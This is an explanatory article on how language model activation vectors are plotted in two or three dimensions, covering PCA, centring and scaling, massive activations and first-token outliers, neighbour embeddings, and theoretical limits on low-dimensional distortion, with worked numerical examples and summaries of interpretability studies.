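# Plotting language model representations in three dimensions: methods and distortions

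## What do the points in a plot of a language model's representations stand for?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and computes a new list for each piece at every stage of processing. To study what these lists contain, researchers often treat each one as a point in space and plot the points in two or three dimensions. In such plots, the days of the week have formed a ring, and emotions have spread out from unpleasant to pleasant.

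Depending on the plot, a single point may stand for one word in one sentence, a whole encyclopedia entry, or the average over 1,200 short stories.

### From text to vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token in English text. The smallest model in the report, Llama 3.1 8B, represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers, which are successive stages of computation. The largest uses 16,384 numbers per token and has 126 layers.

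Llama is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. In every layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction.

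An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A paragraph of 100 tokens gives 3,200 vectors in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, one per token after each of the 32 layers, or about 13 million numbers. Because attention brings in context, the vector for "bank" after a few layers differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

The architecture of a language model gives no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 1,017, to mean something by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that connect it to the layers, and the model would behave exactly as before. It therefore makes little sense to pick three of the 4,096 coordinates and plot those. A rotation does preserve the distances and angles between vectors, which a plot is meant to show.

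### Distance, angle and spread

Two dimensions are enough to define the measures. Take three points: A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 0).

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. The distance from A to B is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the distance from A to C is √(0² + 4²) = 4, so C is A's nearest neighbour.

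Cosine similarity ignores length and compares the directions of two vectors from the origin. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For A and B it is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, and for A and C it is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. B is therefore A's nearest neighbour by this measure, so describing points as "close" means little without naming the measure used.

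The centroid is the mean of the points, here (4, 4). Variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the centroid, here (1 + 20 + 17) / 3, or about 12.7. The first coordinate contributes 2 of this and the second contributes 10.7. Explained variance is the share of the total variance that lies along the directions a plot shows, so a plot of only the second coordinate would have an explained variance of 84%.

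Most plotting methods move the origin to the centroid of the points. This doesn't change the distances between points, but it does change the cosine similarities. For A and B, the cosine similarity drops from 1 to −0.45.

### Making a plot

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) drew a three-dimensional map of the characters a language model can play. Their procedure is a good one to follow because they report each choice.

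A plot starts with a set of texts. The team listed 275 roles, such as *editor*, *jester* and *ghost*, and wrote five instructions for each role and 240 questions shared by all the roles, giving 1,200 responses per role. A second model graded how fully each response stayed in character, and the team dropped the responses that failed. Other plots start from much less text. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, used passages from books written before 1919.

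The points also depend on which layer the vectors come from. Lu and colleagues used the middle one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a layer about two-thirds of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how an older Claude model counts the characters in a line of text, and plotted layer 2. Researchers also choose where in the layer to take the vectors. Ning and colleagues saved six vectors per token at every layer. Only two belong to the residual stream, and the rest are outputs of the layer's separate parts before the model adds anything back to the stream.

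A point also depends on the token position its vector comes from. The weekday plots use the vector at the weekday itself. In an exercise on Northeastern University's course page *Week 4*, students compare puns with ordinary sentences at the final token, where the punchline comes. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the vectors from the 50th token of a story onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then.

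Many researchers plot averages of many vectors. Lu and colleagues averaged over all tokens of a response and then over all the responses they had kept for a role, so a dot labelled *ghost* represents between ten and 1,200 responses. Averaging before fitting the projection is called pre-aggregation, and it greatly affects what the plot can show. The weekday plots don't use it and have one dot per prompt. For their layer-by-layer plots, Ning and colleagues fitted the projection to all the individual vectors first, then averaged only for display.

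Most teams adjust the vectors before projecting them. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all role vectors from each one. Sofroniew and colleagues did the same across emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. Ning and colleagues rescaled vectors to length 1 for many of their plots, because the long vectors of the late layers would otherwise dominate the plots. They chose not to subtract the mean, to keep the origin in place.

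A projection then reduces the thousands of dimensions to two or three by keeping a few directions and dropping the rest. In the small example, keeping only the second coordinate puts A, B and C at 4, 8 and 0. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components, labelled PC1, PC2 and onward. Neighbour embeddings such as t-SNE and UMAP instead place the points so that near neighbours stay near, without using straight axes. Users can also choose an axis by hand. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) describe a Google tool in which the user types two search terms and the line between the centroids of the matching points becomes an axis.

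The last step is to draw and colour the points. OpenAI's *Visualizing embeddings in 3D*, a short tutorial, plots 200 entries from the encyclopedic database DBpedia and colours them by category (artist, plant, village and so on). It uses a separate embedding model that returns one vector of 1,536 numbers for a whole text, so the points are not per-token activations. The category labels come from outside the vectors, so they provide an independent check on the positions. In the persona map, Lu and colleagues shaded each role by its projection onto the "Assistant Axis", the difference between the model's ordinary assistant vector and the mean role vector. At the middle layer, that axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with PC1, so the shift from red to blue largely repeats a point's position along PC1 and does not independently confirm it.

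| Plot | What one point stands for | Number of points | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* | One weekday token in one prompt | 49 | PC1 and PC2 |
| Encyclopedia entries, OpenAI | One whole text | 200 | PC1 to PC3 |
| Character counts, Gurnee and colleagues | Mean over all tokens at one count | 150 | PC1 to PC3, then PC4 to PC6 |
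| Personas, Lu and colleagues | Mean over the responses kept for one role | 377 to 463, depending on the model | PC1 to PC3 |
| Emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues | Mean over 1,200 stories about one emotion | 171 | PC1 and PC2; separately, UMAP |

### Closeness, groups and shape

People use such a plot to see which points lie close together, which form groups, and what shape they make as a whole. The engineers and researchers Smilkov and colleagues interviewed at Google had similar aims. They wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours, to find clusters and see the overall geometry, and to find meaningful directions, such as the step from "man" to "woman".

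Sofroniew and colleagues claim that the vectors for fear and anxiety are close together, based on cosine similarities they computed without using a plot. Claiming that vectors form a group is stronger than claiming that a pair is close, because a group also needs some separation from everything outside it. To find groups, they ran k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to its nearest centroid, with the number of groups set to ten. They used UMAP only to display the result.

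A claim about shape concerns all the points at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that their 150 averages follow a twisting curve, something like a helix in the first three components. A smooth curve or surface that the data lie on or near is called a manifold. A plot can show some features accurately while distorting others. For example, two groups may be truly distinct even though the width of the gap between them on the page is meaningless.

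### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Several of these studies support their plots with other methods. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. Gurnee and colleagues trained one that predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. They add that this does not mean the model represents the count along a straight line, and their plots show a curve.

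Steering means changing an activation vector while the model runs to see how the output changes. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a common method, which is to average the vectors of several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and use the difference as a direction for "truth". When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant end of their axis, the models became more likely to fully take on another identity.

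A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) credits the method to two 2023 papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and the other by Cunningham and colleagues. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, objects that such features break a curve into many small pieces that look unrelated. That seems fair for its example, a curve of rhyming words whose features have labels about "Port", "Horde" and "Corporate". The criticism fits the character-count curve less well, since Gurnee and colleagues used a related method to find ten features that cover that curve in order, each active over its own range of counts.

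### A short history

Plots of this kind predate the transformer. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) used PCA to plot 1,000-dimensional word vectors for countries and their capitals. They took the result as a sign that the model had learned the relation between them without supervision. Each word then had a single vector, regardless of the sentence it appeared in. Google's Embedding Projector (2016) let users rotate and zoom such plots in three dimensions and choose among the first ten principal components. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents a tool that handles millions of points. By 2024 researchers were plotting activations inside large models, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* showed circles of weekdays and months. Anthropic's character-count curve followed in October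 2025, and the persona and emotion maps appeared in 2026, as did attempts to explain the shapes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to a regularity in text: how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that steering along such curves, from one centroid to the next, changes a model's output smoothly. Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) revisited the weekdays in excerpts of ordinary web text and found that the vectors for any one day were widely scattered.

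## How does principal component analysis make the picture, and what does it leave out?

Most of the plots described so far come from principal component analysis (PCA). It has almost no settings to tune, and its axes are actual directions in the model's activation space. Points that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in that space, but points that look close together may also be far apart there. PCA's main weakness is that a few extreme values can dominate the plot, and language models routinely produce such values.

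### Finding the components

Principal component analysis starts with a data matrix whose rows are n activation vectors, each with d coordinates. The usual method, as described on a Northeastern University course page, is to centre the data, find the directions of greatest variance and project the points onto the first few. Subtracting the centroid from every row gives the centred matrix X.

A direction is a vector v of length 1. A point's position along v is the dot product x·v, the sum of products also used in cosine similarity. After centring, these positions average zero, so the variance along v is the average of their squares. This equals vᵀCv, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how strongly two coordinates rise and fall together. PC1 is the direction with the largest vᵀCv.

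The eigenvectors of C solve this problem. An eigenvector v is a direction that C stretches without turning, so Cv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because C is symmetric, it has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The variance along an eigenvector of length 1 is λ. The variance along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, which can't exceed the largest of them. So PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Repeating the argument among the directions perpendicular to PC1 gives PC2, and repeating it among those perpendicular to both gives PC3.

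Software often skips C, which would have nearly 17 million entries for a model with 4,096 coordinates, and computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ instead. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by n. The dot products of a centred vector with PC1, PC2 and PC3 are its coordinates in the plot. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same data.

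Centring the three points from before, A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 0), moves them to (−1, 0), (2, 4) and (−1, −4). Their covariance matrix has 2 and 10.67 on the diagonal and 4 off it, and its eigenvalues are 12.23 and 0.44. PC1 is the direction (0.36, 0.93), and the points land at −0.36, 4.45 and −4.09 along it. PC1 accounts for 12.23 of the total variance of 12.67, or 96.6%, compared with 84% for the second coordinate alone.

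### What "best" means here

People often call a PCA plot the best three-dimensional view of the data. This is true in the sense that, of all the flat three-dimensional slices through the full space, the PCA slice has the smallest total squared distance to the points. By Pythagoras, a centred point's squared length equals the squared length of its projection plus its squared distance from that projection. The sum of the squared lengths is fixed, so the directions that keep the most variance, which PCA chooses, also minimize the total squared distance.

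The same quantity measures how much of the distance *between* points survives. The squared distance between two points is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. When one adds this up over all pairs of centred points, the dot products combine into the squared length of the sum of all the points, which is zero. What remains is:

sum of squared distances over all pairs = n × sum of squared lengths

The projected points are centred too, so the identity also holds for them. Explained variance is therefore the share of total squared pairwise distance that the plot retains. In the example, the squared distances are 25, 16 and 73, which sum to 114. Along PC1 they are 23.2, 13.9 and 73.0, which sum to 110.1, again 96.6% of the total.

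Explained variance is based on squared distances, so it understates how much of the typical distance a plot preserves. In a plot with an explained variance of 36%, the root-mean-square distance between points is 60% of its true size. Squaring also gives distant pairs more weight. A pair 10 apart counts a hundred times as much as a pair 1 apart, so a plot can have a high explained variance and still get most of the close neighbours wrong.

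PCA chooses directions only by how much the vectors spread along them, so the Northeastern page is too generous when it tells students that PCA preserves "the most important structure". If a change of topic moves a vector by 10 and a change from statement to question moves it by 1, the plot will show topics, even if the difference between statement and question matters more to what the model writes next. Ning and colleagues also caution that PCA assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure.

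### Distances can shrink but not grow

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared differences along each of the d perpendicular directions. The plot keeps three of these squares and drops the rest. Squares are never negative, so the distance in the plot is at most the true distance.

In any orthogonal projection, including one onto three random directions, two points are at least as far apart in the model as they are in the picture. This also holds for points that weren't used to choose the directions. Points that look close together in the picture may therefore be far apart in the model.

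The second case can be severe even when the explained variance is high. In one example, 80 points lie in four dimensions. Their first three coordinates place them on the corners of a cube with sides of length 4, ten points to a corner. The fourth coordinate is 0 for all but two of them, which share a corner and have fourth coordinates of 3 and −3. The variance is 4 along each side of the cube and only 0.225 along the fourth direction, so PCA keeps the cube and discards the fourth direction. The two unusual points are 6 apart but land on the same spot, even though the plot's explained variance is 98.2%. Two ordinary points on neighbouring corners are only 4 apart and look clearly separate.

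If a PCA plot shows a gap between two groups, the groups are at least that far apart in the vectors given to PCA, though the gap may not be meaningful. An overlap in the plot is only weak evidence that the groups overlap in those vectors, because they may separate along a direction that the plot leaves out.

The guarantee also depends on drawing all axes to the same scale. Many plotting programs stretch each axis to fill the frame, and some analysts deliberately divide the positions along each component by their standard deviation, which is called whitening. Enlarging every axis by the same factor is harmless, but stretching one more than the others lengthens some distances relative to the rest. For A, B and C, the two components have standard deviations of 3.50 and 0.66, so equalising them stretches PC2 by a factor of 5.3 relative to PC1. The three distances, which were 5, 4 and 8.5, all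 become 8.6 in units of the PC1 axis. Whitening turns any three points that don't lie on a line into an equilateral triangle, so the picture contains no information about their original distances.

Dropping coordinates, however, can make the angle between two vectors larger or smaller. For example, (1, 5) and (−1, 5) agree in the large second coordinate and differ in the small first one. Their cosine similarity falls from 0.92 to −1 when we keep only the first coordinate. For (1, 5) and (1, −5), it rises from −0.92 to 1.

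### Centring and scaling

The guarantee applies to the vectors given to PCA. Researchers usually alter the model's vectors before this step, and each alteration changes which distances the plot represents.

Without centring, the first direction reflects where the cloud lies as well as how it spreads. For A, B and C, it becomes (0.63, 0.78), which is 6 degrees from the line between the origin and the centroid and about 18 degrees from the true PC1. This direction accounts for 95.8% of the total squared length, which is close to the earlier 96.6% but measures something else. Most of it (72% of the total) comes from the position of the centroid, not from differences between the points. Keeping the origin can make sense, for instance when the question is about directions from it, but the percentages from such a plot are not shares of pairwise distance. The one-sided guarantee still holds.

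Scaling every vector to length 1 removes differences in length but keeps direction. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so the plot reflects cosine similarity. A and B, which are 5 apart but point the same way, become a single point. Scaling is useful when length mostly reflects something uninteresting, such as how deep in the model a vector comes from, but harmful when length carries the information of interest.

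Standardising means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have a variance of 1 before PCA. A coordinate that barely varies then counts as much as one that varies a lot. Unlike centring or scaling to unit length, standardising depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the residual stream first would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but standardising would then give a different picture. In trained models a few coordinates are special, so this dependence on the axes is not a decisive objection to standardising.

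### Extreme coordinates and extreme tokens

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between tokens in four language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In the later layers, one to five of the 768 coordinates dominated the similarity, and they called these "rogue dimensions". The effect was strongest in XLNet, where a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity in two layers. In its final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. When they removed it, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 coordinates explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones, so that coordinate had almost entirely determined which tokens looked alike.

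The conclusions were similar for Euclidean distance. The experiments did not involve PCA, but by the identity above, a coordinate that contributes most of the squared distance also contributes most of the variance, so PC1 will lie close to it. Centring removes the offset of 180 but not the extra variance. Standardising removes both, and it brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity. The rogue coordinates influenced the models' predictions much less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

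A second kind of outlier occurs only on particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single numbers thousands of times larger than their neighbours. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. These values were always in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. At most four of roughly 40,000 numbers were this large. They appeared abruptly at layer 2, stayed almost constant through the middle of the model, and faded in the last few layers. Sun and colleagues distinguish them from "outlier features", which are coordinates that are large on many tokens, and found that the two did not overlap in the LLaMA2 models they checked.

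One such token is enough to largely determine the direction of PC1. Suppose a passage has 128 tokens, of which 127 form a cloud with a total variance of 100, and the first token lies 1,000 away from the centre of that cloud. After centring, the distance between this token and the rest contributes about 7,750 to the total variance, and the spread within the cloud contributes about 99. PC1 then explains at least 98.7% of the variance. A plot would show one dot far to the side and 127 dots piled on top of each other.

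Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version for PCA without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the summed squared lengths of the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the others line up with the first. The sum of squares along the first token's direction is exactly M + αR. The leading direction has the largest sum of squares by definition, so its sum is at least M + αR. Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower bound on the leading direction's share. If M is 50 times R, the share is at least 98%, whatever the rest of the text contains. To test whether the first token's huge vector causes this concentration, they blocked the first MLP in LLaMA3 8B from writing to that token. The huge vector never formed, and the representations stayed spread over many directions.

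Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect for centred PCA, the version most plots use. They ran roughly 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each of several open models and took the residual stream at a middle layer. They then fitted PCA with and without certain tokens.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | First position left out | Special tokens also left out |
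|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start-of-text marker, nearly all the variance came from the first token of each passage. Without that token, the remaining variance is spread thinly across many components. Neither PC2 nor PC3 can explain more variance than PC1, so a three-dimensional plot of the remaining Llama tokens keeps at most 8.6% of the total squared distance between them. An accurate plot of ordinary tokens may therefore have an explained variance below 10%, even though a plot dominated by first tokens can reach 97% and show almost nothing useful about the others.

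The table shows that dropping the first token, though commonly recommended, often fails. It changes little in Qwen and Pythia, or in Llama when the marker is missing, so other tokens must also have extreme vectors. Excluding unusually long vectors is safer. In an early layer of another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan excluded every vector longer than five times the median, which removed 0.8% of the vectors and cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median removed the same percentage, so there is a wide gap between ordinary and extreme vectors, and the exact threshold hardly matters there.

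The picture also depends on the layer. In the small model Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 93% after layer 3 and 78% after layer 9. It then falls to 6% after the final normalisation, a rescaling step just before the model makes its prediction. In untrained copies, it never exceeds about 5%. PCA plots from successive layers could therefore seem to show all the representations collapsing onto a line and spreading out again, when only the extreme tokens have changed that much.

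Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B both predict much worse without the variation along this PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced each vector's position along PC1 with the overall average and let the model continue. The prediction error rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. When they used the average for each token position instead, Llama's error went back to 2.60. So Llama needs the large value, but the value seems to add almost nothing that the model uses beyond the token's position. Sun and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LLaMA2, where setting the massive activations to zero wrecked the model but setting them to their average did no harm. In Qwen, PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance but barely predicts how uncertain the model is about the next token, with an R² of 0.04, compared with 0.68 for the other directions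 together.

Explained variance can mislead in the same way for sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan trained some on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. I would therefore be cautious about any very high figure for raw token vectors. High figures can be legitimate, though. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that, for transformers trained on an artificial random process, the first three components explain over 90% of the variance in most settings.

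Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the extreme values in six models to one input coordinate of an early feed-forward part. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. On the first token of a random sequence it had a value of 8.8, while every other coordinate stayed below 2 in absolute value. When the team fed the feed-forward part random numbers, the huge outputs appeared if the largest number was at coordinate 894, but not if it was at either of two other coordinates they tried. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector also becomes nearly the same for every input at the layer where it grows, so the distant dot in a plot has little to do with the text.

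Models can sometimes be built without such values. Sun and colleagues added extra vectors to the attention part to serve as fixed biases, and models trained this way did not need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave two small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the outlier reappeared inside it. Very large values can also overflow when activations are saved for plotting. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and turned into infinities.

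### An example with GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues faced most of these issues at once. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA-7B. They call the first model GPT-2 Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2 rather than the 36-block Large version. For LLaMA, they first used PCA to reduce the 4,096 coordinates to 512 to save memory, then made all their plots from those 512.

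Both models had very long vectors at the first position. To find out whether the start marker was responsible, the team fed in every token of the vocabulary on its own. The vast majority of LLaMA's tokens produced a long vector when they came first, so the position matters more than the marker. The team therefore left the first position out of most plots. They kept it in the plots about token position because they had scaled all vectors there to length 1, which gives an extreme vector no more weight than any other.

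Their most novel finding concerns the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts before the model adds them to the residual stream. In PCA plots of the middle layers, the two kinds of output occupy different regions in both models, with or without scaling to length 1. The one-sided guarantee means the plotted averages are at least that far apart in the full space. The plots show less about single vectors, because the team averaged over all passages before plotting, which removes most of the scatter. A separate UMAP plot of 500,000 vectors without averaging also showed the two regions, so averaging did not create the division. The cause is less clear. The team did not centre the data, and each part may add a roughly constant vector whatever the text is about. That alone would separate the groups, and would be much less interesting than a difference in the information they carry.

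The second finding is about position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text to the token's embedding. Ning and colleagues averaged the residual stream over passages and middle layers to get one point per position, then plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components. Every pair showed a regular wave, and together the waves form a kind of helix. The plots alone would be weak evidence, because PCA can bend smoothly ordered data into curves by itself, but Ning and colleagues credit the discovery to earlier work by Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia on GPT-2's own position vectors.

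LLaMA has no such vectors and encodes position by rotating quantities inside attention. Its plots show a long tail of early positions that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappears in the later components. Ning and colleagues suggest that the rotation may cause the pattern, or that the outputs of attention may become more alike as each token has more earlier text to draw on. They concluded that their plots were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

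## How much must three dimensions distort, and is a third dimension better than two?

PCA never lengthens a distance, but it can shrink distances very unevenly. No other method can avoid distortion altogether, because at most four points can be equally far from one another in three dimensions, compared with 4,097 in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A three-dimensional plot loses less than a two-dimensional one, but in controlled studies readers have rarely gained much from the third dimension, partly because a screen is flat.

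### Equidistant points

Three dimensions can hold at most four equidistant points, which form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. To see why, suppose n points are all a distance of 1 apart and one of them is at the origin. The other n − 1 points are then vectors of length 1, and the dot product of any two is 1/2. A weighted sum of these vectors, with weights c₁, c₂ and so on, has squared length ½(c₁² + c₂² + …) + ½(c₁ + c₂ + …)², which is zero only if every weight is zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent and need n − 1 dimensions, so n can be at most four in three dimensions. With five points, the best arrangement puts one point above a triangle and one below it, and its longest distance is 1.31 times its shortest.

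Many high-dimensional datasets come close to this case, with points that are nearly equidistant, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. In a round Gaussian cloud with d coordinates, every coordinate varies independently and by the same amount. The squared distance between two points is a sum of d independent squares, and its standard deviation is √(2/d) times its mean. With 4,096 coordinates this is 2.2%, so the distances vary by only about 1.1%. Bergam and colleagues made deliberately chosen changes of about 1% to the squared distances among 200 equidistant points, and t-SNE produced very different pictures.

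A packing argument gives a minimum for the distortion. Suppose a three-dimensional picture shows n equidistant points, with the closest pair 1 apart and the farthest pair D apart. Balls of radius 1/2 around the points don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius D + 1/2 centred on any one of the points. Comparing volumes gives n × (1/2)³ ≤ (D + 1/2)³, or:

D ≥ (n^(1/3) − 1) / 2

For 1,000 points, D is at least 4.5, so some pairs look at least 4.5 times as far apart as others, although all the true distances are equal. A sharper argument, which uses the fact that no shape of a given diameter has more volume than a ball, doubles the bound to 9. In two dimensions, the two bounds are 15.3 and 30.6.

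The bound applies to every method, including nonlinear ones. Equidistant points vary equally in all n − 1 directions, so in PCA no three components capture more of the variance than any other three. For 1,000 points, the first three components explain 3/999 of the variance, or 0.3%.

### Keeping only the neighbours

A common defence of two- and three-dimensional plots is that they need not preserve every distance, as long as neighbours stay close and other points stay farther away. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies whether plots can meet this weaker goal. It represents a dataset as a graph, with a link between each pair of neighbouring points. A picture preserves the graph if linked points are less than some distance r apart and unlinked points are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every link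 by measuring distances in the picture. With a smaller α, some unlinked points may be closer together than some linked ones.

A hub can have many neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. For α = 1, each neighbour must be within r of the hub but more than r from the others, so the lines from the hub to any two neighbours must be more than 60 degrees apart. At most five neighbours can meet this condition in two dimensions, and at most twelve in three. If the hub has 13, a three-dimensional picture must show at least one too far from the hub or at least two close enough to look like neighbours.

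Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to log n, even when α is small and even when the points fall into clear clusters. They use doubling dimension, which depends on how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the dimension needed grows slightly more slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n.

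They conclude that low-dimensional plots are "doomed to misrepresent a portion of the neighborhood structure", but their general theorem does not establish this for plots of ordinary size. For α = 1, its lower bound is (log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log 8), which is only 1.3 dimensions for 1,000 points and doesn't pass 3 until n exceeds about a million. They also cite an older theorem by Reiterman and colleagues that is much stronger for ordinary Euclidean space. It shows that nearly all graphs need at least n/15 dimensions, or 67 for 1,000 points. However, in a typical graph of this kind, every point is a neighbour of about half the others, which is unlike most real data. Chains and rings can fit in a few dimensions, so these theorems don't rule out an accurate picture of a ring of weekdays.

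### How many dimensions would be enough?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that preserves all the distances approximately. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into k dimensions that changes every squared distance by at most a fraction ε, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 1,000 points and a tolerance of 50%, the formula gives 4 × 6.908 / 0.0833, or about 332 dimensions. The result does not depend on the original number of dimensions. A million points would require twice as many, about 663. With a tolerance of 10%, 1,000 points would require 5,921 dimensions, more than the 4,096 that Llama 3.1 8B has. Fewer may be enough for a particular dataset, but Snoeck and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Larsen and Nelson that growth with log n is unavoidable in general.

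The proof uses random projection, which projects the points onto k perpendicular directions chosen at random and enlarges the result so that squared distances are correct on average. With k chosen as above, the chance that a given pair falls outside the tolerance is at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them falls outside is at most 1 − 1/n. This is less than 1, so at least one suitable projection exists.

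With only three random directions, the errors are much larger. After the rescaling, the squared distance between two points behaves like the average of k squared Gaussian numbers, so its standard deviation is √(2/k) times its true value, or 0.82 times for k = 3. The table gives the results for pairs whose true distance is 1.

| Random directions kept | Relative standard deviation of squared distance | Range of the middle 90% of distances | Pairs with squared distance within 50% |
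|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.23 to 1.73 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.34 to 1.61 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.63 to 1.35 | 76% |
| 332 | 0.08 | 0.94 to 1.06 | nearly all |

The third direction helps, but more than half the pairs still miss even this loose tolerance.

### Why real activations can do better

Unlike random projection, PCA chooses its axes based on the data. If the points lie exactly in a three-dimensional slice of the activation space, a three-dimensional PCA plot loses nothing. The activations of the transformers trained on an artificial random process come close to lying in such a slice.

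The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variance. It is the square of the sum of the PCA eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If m directions share the variance equally, the ratio is m. For a Gaussian cloud of any shape, the relative standard deviation of the squared distances between points is √(2/participation ratio), so the distances become nearly equal only when many directions share the variance.

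Delisle and Tan report that PC1 accounts for 2.9% of the variance among ordinary Llama-3.1-8B tokens. Because no other component has a larger share, the participation ratio is at least 1/0.029, or about 34, and reaching half the variance takes at least 18 components. If the cloud were Gaussian, the standard deviation of its squared distances would be at most 24% of their mean. Three dimensions are far too few for such data with any method.

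Data that vary in many directions can still have a simple shape. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A helix takes up three dimensions of space but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along it is enough to locate a point. The character count likewise locates a point on the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found, but they plotted six components to show the curve's form.

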